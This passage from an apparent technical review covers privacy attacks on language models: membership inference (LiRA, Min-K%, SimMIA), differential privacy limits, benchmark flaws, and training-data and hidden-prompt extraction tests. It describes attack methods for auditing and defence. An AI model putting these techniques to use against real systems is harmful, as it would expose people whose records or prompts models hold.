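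In the main experiment, each model was trained for one pass over its data, with about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio comes from research on how best to use a fixed amount of training compute, and models that follow it are called compute-optimal.

| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
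| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than random guessing on every model but never reached an AUC of 0.7. Even on the most vulnerable model, it ranked a random non-member above a random member about 30% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues had expected about the same result at every model size, because the training data grew in proportion to the model. They suggest that small differences between training runs may matter a lot when the attack finds so few members, and that 20 tokens per parameter may not be the right ratio for this comparison. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the true positive rate rose steadily with model size.

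The uneven results are a problem for a developer who wants to test a large model with little compute. A full LiRA test of the billion-parameter model took 128 reference models, each trained on about 20 billion tokens, for a total of about 2.6 trillion. Few developers would train their largest model another 128 times to test its privacy. They could attack a small version instead, but the table gives no rule for predicting the large model's AUC from the small one's.

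Repeated training on the same texts made the attack much stronger. The AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model that made one pass over its data, and 0.744 for another that made two passes over half as much. A 140-million-parameter model trained on about 500,000 texts for 20 passes had an AUC of 0.604 after the first pass, 0.864 after the second and 0.944 after the third. After 13 passes, the attack was almost perfect. The low figures for one pass should therefore not reassure a company that trains a model many times on a small set of customer records.

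The amount of training data also mattered. With the 140-million-parameter model trained for one pass, the AUC peaked at 0.753 for about a million texts and was below 0.7 for both very small and very large training sets. Removing duplicates from C4 hardly changed the AUC (0.683 before, 0.680 after), but this removed only about 4% of the texts.

Hayes and colleagues mostly report AUC because it is easier to show in a graph, so their main result has the weakness that Carlini and colleagues identified. In the two-pass experiment, for example, the AUC rose sharply after the second pass, but the true positive rate at very low false positive rates did not.

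They also present their results as an upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve, since their attacker knows the target's design and training method and draws on the same pool of texts. Outsiders seldom know that much about a commercial model, so they usually have to use attacks that don't need reference models. But the limit holds only until someone finds a better attack. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) describes one that improves the true positive rate by more than 25% over strong earlier methods when false positives are rare.

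### When few of the texts are members

Half of the examples in the membership game are members, but the share may be far smaller outside the game. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 texts, of which 100 are members, with an attack that has a 5% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate. The attack flags 5 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so just under 5% of the 104 flagged texts are members.

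By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is a member by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Here it multiplies odds of 1 to 99 by five, giving about 1 to 20. Most flags would be right only if the true positive rate were more than 99 times the false positive rate. If the new attack's 25% is a relative improvement, it would raise the true positive rate from 5% to 6.25%, and about 6% of the flags would be right.

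Hayes and colleagues report true positive rates at fixed false positive rates for models with 140 million and 302 million parameters. The last two columns of this table show those rates applied to the auditor's 10,000 texts.

| False positive rate | True positive rate, 140M | True positive rate, 302M | Flags that are right, 140M | Flags that are right, 302M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.6% | 43.5% | 3% | 4% |
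| 1% | 10.4% | 18.1% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 7.3% | 23% | 42% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 45% | 73% |
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 67% | 90% |

A strict enough cut-off can make most flags correct, but the attack then misses nearly every member. With the larger model and the strictest cut-off, the auditor would expect to find about one of the 100 members.

The table probably overstates how well the attack works, because both models trained on only about 500,000 texts, far fewer than the compute-optimal number. Their AUCs were 0.706 and 0.752, higher than those of the compute-optimal models of the same size. For the compute-optimal 140-million-parameter model, Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores were members and 287 were not, even though half of the pool were members. In a pool where only 1% of texts were members, about 2.4% of the texts above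 the same cut-off would be members.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that when the developer has prevented overfitting and members are rare, far fewer of LiRA's flags are correct, down from nearly all. The scores still rank examples usefully, so the paper recommends LiRA for ranking records by risk rather than for identifying a small set of members with certainty.

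An auditor also has to know the false positive rate, and measuring it requires texts that resemble the training data but were definitely not in it. Developers can set such texts aside before training, but outsiders need the developer's help. Hayes and colleagues say that how to set the rate in real cases is unresolved.

### The verdict on a single text

A person who wants to know whether a model was trained on her diary needs an answer about that one text rather than an average over many. The later conference version of the study, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, reports as one of its main findings that many membership decisions on single texts are no more stable than a coin flip.

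To measure this, Hayes and colleagues trained 125 copies of the 140-million-parameter model on the same texts, and 127 copies of the 302-million-parameter model. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training texts. They attacked every copy with the same reference models. Since the training data never changed, a perfect attack would have classified each text the same way for every copy.

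If a share θ of the copies leads to the verdict "member", two copies picked at random disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ). This "flip rate" is 0 when all the copies agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. Hayes and colleagues counted a verdict as a coin flip if a standard statistical test could not rule out an even split. For the smaller model, this was the case when 52 to 73 of the 125 copies led to the verdict "member".

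The overall results hardly changed from copy to copy; the smaller model's AUC, for instance, had a standard deviation of 0.004. But the verdicts on individual texts changed a great deal. At a false positive rate of 10%, the verdicts resembled coin flips for 19% of the members with the smaller model and 33% with the larger one.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the figures fell to 0.7% and 2.4%, mainly because the attack missed most members every time. Verdicts on the members it did flag were still often unstable. With the larger model, 15% of the correct flags were on texts with coin-flip verdicts, and 42% were on texts with a flip rate of 0.4 or more. An attacker with only one model to examine cannot tell which correct flags were due to chance.

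Hayes and colleagues conclude that such a flag does not reflect reliable knowledge about the text. That conclusion seems too strong when the cut-off is strict. At the 0.1% rate, the attack almost never flagged non-members of either model, and practically no non-members had coin-flip verdicts. If the attack flags a diary in half of the copies but would hardly ever flag one the model had not seen, a flag is still good evidence that the diary was in the data.

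This instability weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If the attack does not flag the diary, its author has learned very little, because the attack might have flagged it after another training run on the same data. A developer who tests one version of a model and then retrains it before release cannot assume that the same texts will still go unflagged.

LiRA identified texts more often when they were longer, contained rare words, or appeared late in training. A test on short, ordinary passages could therefore miss the records most at risk. A text that LiRA correctly flags may still be hard to reconstruct, since the model may never repeat it.

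### What differential privacy guarantees

A failed attack does not show that other attacks would fail too. Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. It is a property of the training method, so a developer has to build it in from the start and cannot test for it after training.

Take two training sets that are identical except that one contains a certain record and the other does not. Training involves chance, so each set could produce many different models. Let S be any group of those possible models. The training method is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if

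Pr(model in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model in S, without the record) + δ

for every such pair of training sets and every S. It must also hold with the two sets swapped. A small ε means that the record makes little difference to the result, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models on which some attack would flag the record. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate for that record, and the one on the right is its false positive rate. So

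true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ close to 0, an attack with a 1% false positive rate can have a true positive rate of at most 2.7%. In the auditor's pool of 10,000 texts, fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct. With ε = 2, the limit rises to 7.4%. LiRA exceeded that limit against both models in the table above, with 10.4% and 18.1%, so a guarantee with ε = 2 would have ruled out those results.

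With ε = 5, the formula allows a true positive rate of 100% at the same false positive rate, so it no longer limits the attack. A developer's statement that it used differential privacy therefore means little unless the developer also reports ε.

Ordinary training computes how to adjust the model's parameters to fit each example better, then averages these adjustments over a batch. The usual method of private training first shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, so that no single example can have a large effect. It then adds random noise, which hides much of the effect that remains. Larger batches reduce the damage from the noise by spreading it over more examples, but they need more computing power.

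### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the beginning. Google called it the largest open-weight language model trained entirely this way. Training used the same data as Google's earlier Gemma 2 models and ran for 100,000 steps, with batches of about 518,000 sequences. The privacy guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so at a false positive rate of 1%, no attack on a single sequence can have a true positive rate above about 7.4%.

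The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time, not a whole document or everything about one person. Google cut and combined its documents to make these sequences, so a long document can fill several. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and it treats repeated sequences as separate records.

The guarantee weakens quickly when a text is repeated, because ε grows in proportion to the number of sequences an attacker wants to detect together. For a text that appears in two sequences, ε is 4, and the limit on the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rises from 7.4% to about 55%. For three sequences, ε is 6, and there is no limit at that false positive rate. These are worst cases, and a real attack might be much less successful. Still, the guarantee gives almost no formal protection to someone whose phone number is on dozens of web pages.

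Google also tested directly for memorised text. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50, allowing for small differences. It found no memorised text in VaultGemma and some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. This is reassuring about repetition, but it is not a membership test, because an attacker can infer that a text was in the training data even if the model never reproduces it.

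The privacy guarantee made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 11% on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without the guarantee. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 52%, compared with 71%. Google estimates that it is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a passage, it did worse than a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

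Part of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe, since VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2 recipe. But some loss is expected, because the training method treats a fact that appears in only one or two documents much like a private detail, so it cannot learn such facts well while ignoring private details.

A less demanding option is to train a model normally and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. Google warns that this can create a false sense of security. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning records. Anything the model memorised earlier stays in it, and anyone with the weights can look for it.

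## Membership inference on models that cannot be retrained

An outside auditor usually cannot train the reference models that LiRA needs, because the company keeps its data and methods secret and even one comparable model may cost too much. Researchers have therefore published attacks that need only the model itself. These attacks differ in how much of the model's output the auditor must see.

### Attacks without reference models

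Some of these attacks use the probability that the model gives each token of a text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) explains one of them, Min-K%, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities of only the least likely tokens, say the lowest 20%. An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, such as a rare name, and a text from the training data should contain fewer. A refinement called Min-K%++ first adjusts each value for how predictable the text is at that point.

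Another attack compares the model's loss on a text with its loss on slightly altered copies, made by swapping a few words for similar ones. If the original has a much lower loss than the copies, the model may have learned its exact wording. Both attacks need token probabilities. Anyone can get these from a model with public weights, but many commercial products return only text.

Hallinan and colleagues' attack works on such products. The tester gives the model the beginning of a document and asks it many times to continue. Each continuation's score is the share of the document's real ending that it reproduces, counting only matches of several words in a row. The tester can keep the highest score, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage it has never seen. The attack tends to improve with more continuations.

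SimMIA, which Yi and Li (2026) introduced in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, also needs only text, but it works one word at a time:

1. Give the model the text up to a certain word and sample the next word repeatedly.
2. Measure how close in meaning the sampled words are to the real one, so that a near miss still counts.
3. Repeat the process with several passages that the model has definitely not seen placed in front of the text.
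4. Divide the second score by the first and average over all the words. Yi and Li found that the unfamiliar passages lower the scores of training texts more than those of other texts.

SimMIA requires many samples. On commercial models, Yi and Li drew 10 samples per word, or roughly 600 for a 32-word passage. Their standard setting of 100 samples per word would take about 6,000.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

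To find out how well such attacks work, researchers need to know exactly what a model was trained on. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data for its OLMo 2 family of models and the order in which it was used. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) uses this information to measure what a model retains of a single document.

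The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, was first trained on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in mid-training. Banaei and colleagues repeated mid-training with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of it with documents of their own. They drew these from 7,814 pairs, matched by source, length and how difficult they already were for the model, and chose one document from each pair by coin flip. The original model, trained on the rest of the data but not the inserted documents, served as the comparison.

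The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents, made up of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange question-and-answer posts. The researchers searched the earlier training data to check that it did not contain these documents, although short or heavily reworded overlaps may remain. Each inserted document appeared in training once.

For every document, they took the average log-probability per token in the new model and subtracted the twin's. This difference was larger for the inserted document than for its partner in 85.4% of pairs, by 0.0221 on average. One exposure thus made each token about 2% more probable. The average effect is beyond doubt, but it varied so much between documents that it rarely identified one of them:

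| Reference model available to the tester | AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| OLMo 2 before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None, best of seven scores | 0.566 | 1.6% | Not reported |
| None, Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% | Not reported |

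No outsider would have the exact twin. Even with it, if only 0.2% of the documents tested were members, more than 99 in 100 documents flagged as members would be flagged wrongly. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of that score's random variation raised the true positive rate with the twin from 3.8% to 8.8%, which still missed most members.

The last column instead concerns whether the model trained on a whole collection of documents. Small effects add up across documents, so with the twin, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting the collection at the 5% significance level. An auditor who had only the published earlier version of the model would need 87 pairs for the same chance.

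These numbers apply only if the auditor also has comparable documents that the model did not see. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers on arXiv, and it made the new model better at arXiv papers in general. Papers that the researchers never inserted gained 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 that an inserted paper gained over its partner. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 of these unseen papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials, an error that testing more papers would not remove.

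The attack found 52% of the StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers when it used the twin as the reference and a separate cut-off for each source. The average effect was about the same for both sources, but it varied far more among the papers.

Repetition also made documents easier to detect. For arXiv papers, the true positive rate was about 6% after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. A company that removes duplicates from its data would therefore make most documents harder to detect.

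The model forgot much of what it learned from each document. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end, compared with 82% for those inserted late. But early documents had a larger initial effect, because training makes smaller adjustments as it goes on. These differences almost cancelled out, so early and late documents had similar effects on the final model, and there was little evidence of forgetting in that model alone.

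Companies usually train a model further as an assistant before releasing it. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the institute's full procedure for this training, and 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, so a test before this training would slightly overstate how easily an attacker could detect single documents in the released model.

The experiment covered one small model and one stage of its training. Each inserted document began at the start of a block of training text, which may have made it easier to detect. The researchers specified the basic comparison with a reference model in advance but added the tests on collections and the separate cut-offs later.

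### Benchmarks that separate texts by date

Many published results for attacks without reference models look much better than these. Yi and Li report an AUC of 0.757 for SimMIA on GPT-5-Chat and 0.867 on Claude Haiku 4.5, although both returned only text. But they did not know what these models were trained on, so they treated Wikipedia material about events in 2015 and 2016 as members and material from March to September 2025 as non-members.

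Such texts differ in the people and events they mention as well as in membership, and a model may predict the newer texts less accurately just because its training data doesn't cover 2025. An attack can then separate the two groups without detecting whether the model trained on any particular text.

WikiMIA, the benchmark on which Yi and Li based theirs, has the same flaw. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in WikiMIA's texts. Without querying a language model, the classifier found 94.7% of the supposed members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best attack proposed on the benchmark.

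Hallinan and colleagues acknowledged this problem with the benchmarks they used, but kept them because few others work for closed models. They also built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. Using the same articles removes most differences in topic, but the two versions still date from different years.

Wang and colleagues solve the problem with checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the texts used just after a checkpoint should resemble those used before it. CheckMIABench tests the model at the checkpoint, with the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members. For the Pythia models, a family with public training data, the members come from the first 97,000 training steps and the non-members from the next 1,500.

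Wang and colleagues then checked the split with classifiers that had no access to the model. These classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, so the texts alone gave no useful sign of membership. Six published attacks also performed near chance, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and a best result of 0.521 on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

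Each of these tests used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, too few to distinguish an AUC of 0.52 from guessing. In the OLMo 2 experiment, which had almost five times as many, Min-K% worked slightly better than chance. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither is evidence that an auditor could use the attack on a single text.

CheckMIABench only works if the developer publishes the data, its exact order and the checkpoints. An auditor can use it to choose an attack, but it doesn't give the attack's error rate on a closed product.

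Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found somewhat higher scores in *OLMo-Detect*, which matches members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best of 15 attacks that needed no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.68. This attack, one of the simplest, divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size. The altered-copies attack reached 0.59.

Much of this success came from maths exercises written for training or testing models. The more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on these exercises and 0.59 on everything else. Banaei and colleagues also point out that the benchmark does not match texts by difficulty, so some attacks may be detecting differences in difficulty.

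Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones. The AUCs changed by up to 0.42, with some rising and others falling. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the plain loss attack's AUC rose by 0.29, while the compression attack's fell by 0.31. A poorly matched benchmark can therefore make a good attack look useless or a useless one look good.

### Why a positive result is not proof

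An author who wants to sue a company for training a model on her work needs to show that a membership inference test would be unlikely to come back positive if the model had not been trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that she cannot show this, because she has no way to establish the test's false positive rate.

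She needs to know the chance that the attack would flag her text if the company had trained the same model without it. To measure that, she would have to repeat the training many times without her text. She cannot do this because she has only one model and does not know what else was in its training data.

She could instead run the attack on other texts that the model has not seen, but the false positive rate on those texts may differ from the rate for her article. Suppose half of all models trained without her article would have a low loss on it, but no model would have a low loss on any of the other texts. She would estimate a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate for her article is 50%.

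Zhang and colleagues consider three ways to find suitable texts for comparison:

- Texts published after the model's training have the same problem as the benchmarks split by date.
- Texts from just before and just after the company's stated cut-off date are more alike. But the date may be inaccurate, and the company may have collected that particular source much earlier. The method also says nothing about older works.
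- Unpublished drafts of the same work are closer still, but a final version usually differs from its drafts. Publishing it also changes what other people write.

They illustrate the last point with Harry Potter. J.K. Rowling could have picked her hero's name at random and might equally well have called him Leo Osborne. Even then, a model that was not trained on the books would assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because the web is full of reviews, articles and fan pages about Harry Potter. A fair test would have to replace the name everywhere in the training data and retrain the model.

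Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks often mistake an unseen example for training data if it closely resembles a training example. A company accused in court could use such mistakes to discredit the auditor.

The argument does not apply if the owner prepares the evidence before publication. Suppose a news site generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of an article. Later, it checks how likely a model finds each of the 1,000. If the model did not train on the chosen string, the chance that this string ranks among the ten most likely is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, with N candidates and a cut-off at rank k,

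false positive rate ≤ k/N.

The bound holds for any model because only k strings can rank in the top k and the site picked the planted string at random. The planted string must not influence anything else in the training data, so Zhang and colleagues suggest meaningless text that no human reader will notice.

A test with a low false positive rate can still miss a lot. The OLMo 2 experiment suggests that a single exposure may leave too little trace, so the site might have to repeat the string on many pages. A company might also strip hidden text from its data. Planting a string now would not help an author whose books are already online.

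Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. An owner can watermark a text by subtly favouring words from a secret, randomly chosen list, and then test whether a model favours the same words. They say this can work when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark, but few owners supply that much of a large model's data. The other kind is getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage.

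These objections apply to claims made by outsiders, which *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes from a privacy audit that the developer runs before release. Zhang and colleagues agree that membership inference is sound when the tester controls the training data. Before training, a developer can set aside records at random or plant random strings, much as Banaei and colleagues did with their coin flips. The non-members then differ from the members only by chance.

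### A model fine-tuned on patient records

Fine-tuned models might seem easier to attack than models that have only had pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The fine-tuning data is usually much smaller. Developers also often train on it several times, and repeated passes over the data made LiRA much stronger in Hayes and colleagues' experiments. The attacker may also be able to use the model from before fine-tuning as a reference.

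*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, October 2025) tested one such model, Llemr, which answers questions about patients' health records. Its developers had fine-tuned it on hospital data with identifying details removed. The researchers took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from the set held back for evaluation.

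| Attack on Llemr | AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.539 | 1.46% |
| Loss on paraphrases | 0.540 | 1.59% |
| Min-K%, best setting | 0.515 | 1.07% |
| Min-K%++, best setting | 0.549 | 1.37% |

All four attacks did only slightly better than guessing. At the 1% false positive rate, the loss attack would flag 146 of the 10,000 members and 100 of the 10,000 non-members, so about 59% of its flags would be correct even with equal numbers of each. Nemecek and colleagues call the access "black-box", but the attacks need token probabilities, so they would not work on a product that returns only text.

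For the second attack, a chatbot reworded the questions and answers, since a real attacker is unlikely to know the exact wording. The attack worked just as well, which suggests it does not depend on memorised phrases. It may work because Llemr learned facts about the patients, or because the two sets differ slightly in content. A classifier without access to the model, like those in CheckMIABench, could have tested the second explanation, but Nemecek and colleagues do not report one.

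The reported tests on Llemr also include no attack that used a reference model. In the OLMo 2 experiment, comparing the model with its earlier version raised the loss attack's AUC from 0.519 to 0.603. The low scores for Llemr therefore do not show that its training records are safe from a stronger attack.

The study also did not test whether an attacker could identify a patient. It assessed each question-and-answer pair separately, but someone who knows a patient's history could ask about many parts of it and combine the results. Nemecek and colleagues plan to try new questions about the same patients.

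Some fine-tuning data is about as hard to detect as pretraining data. In Shi and colleagues' benchmark, the more effective attacks had an average AUC of about 0.6 on two sets of fine-tuning conversations and 0.62 on ordinary web pages from pretraining. On one set of worked maths solutions used in later training, the same attacks reached 0.90. A developer who tests only the conversations could miss the records that are easiest to detect.

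## Model inversion and training-data extraction

In model inversion, an attacker tries to recover data he does not have, whereas membership inference tests whether a model trained on a text the tester already has. Researchers have used the term "model inversion" for three different attacks: reconstructing a typical training example, recovering a hidden input, and getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. Developers mostly test language models for the third, which they call training-data extraction.

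### Faces, hidden prompts and training text

The US standards agency NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2 (2025), treats predictive AI, such as image classifiers, separately from generative AI. It lists model inversion under predictive AI and credits Fredrikson and colleagues with introducing it. In 2015, they attacked a face recognition system that returned a confidence score for each person it was trained to recognise. They adjusted an image until it scored highly for a particular person, which gave them a recognisable picture of that person's face.

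According to NIST, model inversion produces images similar to those in the training set but cannot directly reconstruct the training data. The attack threatens privacy in face recognition because each class is one person, so a typical image of the class looks like that person. A typical image of a class such as "cat" would reveal little about any photograph in the training set.

Later attacks on classifiers did recover real training examples, but they required much more information. One required every other example in the training set, and another used the model's parameters.

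In a text generator, the closest equivalent to a class is the next token rather than a person. Reconstructing a typical passage that leads up to the word "the" exposes nobody, and ordinary use of the model already produces typical text. The private parts of the training data are specific, such as one patient's note or one person's address. An attacker looking for these does not have to work backwards from confidence scores, because the model writes text and may continue a document it has memorised. NIST therefore discusses the recovery of training data from generative AI as extraction.

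Some attacks recover hidden inputs. Many search systems store each document as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained models to turn embeddings back into text, so a company that keeps only the embeddings of its customers' messages may still be keeping the messages in recoverable form. In related work the same year, they trained models to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities a language model gives for the next token.

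NIST covers the theft of hidden prompts and of documents that a product gives its model. It cites a study in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. These prompts and documents reach the model at run time, so filtering the training data or training with differential privacy would not protect them. "Model extraction" is a separate attack that copies the model itself.

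### How testers measure extraction

According to NIST, Carlini and colleagues were the first to demonstrate training-data extraction from a generative language model in practice. They inserted artificial strings into the training data and measured how well the model had memorised them. Later researchers extracted real text from GPT-2. Some models output information such as email addresses more than 8% of the time, although they could pair an address with the wrong person.

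*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for training-data extraction. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and counts the passage as extracted if the model continues with exactly the other 50. Google ran a similar test on VaultGemma.

The chance of producing a given continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a continuation is 50 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it will produce the whole continuation 61% of the time. At 90% per token, it will do so only 0.5% of the time. A model therefore has to give nearly every token a very high probability to reproduce a long passage reliably, which is why a long match is good evidence of memorisation.

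Testers often make the model choose its most likely token at every step, so that the same prompt always produces the same output. If the model ranks the correct token second at just one step, the passage fails the exact-match test, even if the model has memorized the rest. Testers therefore also count near matches.

The length of the opening also affects the result. NIST says that extraction works better when the attacker supplies more specific and complete information. A test with a 50-token opening simulates an attacker who already has half of the passage, such as someone with a partly censored document, and may overstate what someone without that text could extract.

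### Google's tests of the Gemma models

Google has published extraction results with several releases of Gemma, its family of models with public weights. The first report, *Gemma* (2024), counts a text as memorised if the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly. It also counts near matches, within an edit distance of 10%. *Gemma 2* (2024) applies both rules to a uniform sample of the whole training set, and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) follows the earlier method.

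| Model | Memorisation rate | Near matches compared with exact ones | Personal data in memorised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Comparable to Google's older PaLM models | About 50% more text | Some potentially personal data |
| Gemma 2 | Below 0.1% | More, but still few | No high-severity data, 0.00026% lower-severity |
| Gemma 3 | Much lower than earlier models | About 24 times as much text | None found |
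| Gemma 4 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Memorisation rates fell from one release to the next, but near matches became a much larger part of the total. If Google had counted only exact matches for Gemma 3, it would have missed about 96% of the memorised text and overstated the improvement.

Google checked text that Gemma 3 had memorised for personal data by running it through an automated service with broad detection rules, and counted everything the service flagged, whatever the severity. Google expects such rules to flag too much, so finding nothing is fairly strong evidence that the text contains none of the kinds of data the rules recognise. The rules are probably better at detecting a phone number than a story that identifies someone without naming them.

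The figure of 0.00026% for Gemma 2 may be a share of all the text Google tested, although Google describes it as a share of the memorised data. A share of the memorised data that small would require at least 385,000 memorised passages. At a memorisation rate below 0.1%, Google would have had to test more than 385 million passages to find that many.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) gives no memorisation rate in its chapters on evaluation and safety. Google DeepMind says it filtered the training data to reduce the risk of recitation and remove certain personal information. Filtering should help, but only a test on the trained model can show how much it still memorised. Outsiders can download the weights but cannot repeat Google's earlier test, because it requires a random sample of the training data, which they don't have.

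### Memory or a good guess

A capable model can also produce a passage from its training data because the passage is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on comparable text that the model had not seen to find out how often this happens.

Researchers gave the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 10 tokens. It did so for 7.54% of these passages and for about 1.84% of similar passages that it had not trained on. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore predictable text rather than evidence of memorisation.

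Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a rule. Each passage gets a score, such as the probability that the model will produce it. The tester also scores N comparable unseen passages and calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

To limit false positives to 1% using 999 unseen passages, the tester calls a passage memorised only if it scores higher than the tenth-highest unseen one. Another unseen passage drawn in the same way would be wrongly called memorised at most 1% of the time.

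The rule handles some misleading tests automatically. If a tester asks a model to repeat a passage already in the prompt, the model will do so whether or not it trained on the passage. The unseen passages then score just as high, so nothing counts as memorised. In a less obvious case, Cooper and colleagues repeated a published test that searches for a short prompt that will make a model produce a known quotation. The test got Llama 2 to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also got Llama 2 to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

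The guarantee depends on how well the unseen passages match the others. Testers can use, for example, Wikipedia entries written after the training cut-off, but this has the same problem as benchmarks that separate texts by date, and the test may overestimate memorisation. Cooper and colleagues accept that testers can only match the two groups as well as they can.

With the large Llama 3.1 model, they also found memorised text that nobody could extract by sampling. The probability cut-off for counting a 50-token book passage as memorised was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. These numbers are tiny because each is a product of 50 probabilities, and they correspond to an average of about 29% to 38% per token. A passage just above the cut-off is more probable than comparable unseen text, but an attacker would need an impossible number of attempts to generate it.

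Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of tries. Failure to produce a passage is not evidence that it was absent from the training data, because the model may have memorised it in a way that the test cannot bring out.

### Passages that are almost right

In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, a paper for the 2026 Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, Chen and Shokri measured how much training text narrowly fails the exact test. They took 1,000 training texts from each of seven sources, gave Pythia models all but the last 10 tokens of each text, and counted how many of those 10 were not the model's first choice.

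The 6.9-billion-parameter model got all 10 tokens right for 10.5% of the texts. It got one token wrong for 8.2% of them and two wrong for 10.6%. Computer code was the most exposed, with more than 40% of code texts reproduced exactly. Larger models made fewer mistakes.

Chen and Shokri call the other 89.5% partially memorised, which is an overstatement. That group includes texts where the model got only one or two tokens right, and any competent model can guess a few common words. Even some of the exact matches may be predictable, since Cooper and colleagues found many false positives with continuations of the same length. The texts with one or two errors are a better indication of what an exact test misses.

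They then tried to recover the texts the model got slightly wrong, using membership scores to guide the choice of each token. On average across the seven sources, this recovered 9.1% of the texts with one error and 0.2% of those with two. However, it lost about 13% of the texts the model would otherwise have reproduced correctly. Alone, the attack would recover about as much text as ordinary generation. An attacker who used both would gain less than 1% of all the texts.

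The gain is small, but it shows that a text can fail the exact test and still be recoverable. The attack also needs the probabilities of the model's most likely tokens, up to 20 at each step in the experiment. A company can make the attack harder by returning fewer of these probabilities, or none.

### Whether membership scores help an attacker

Membership scores might also help an attacker choose the best of several continuations or check whether the chosen one is correct. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tested both uses.

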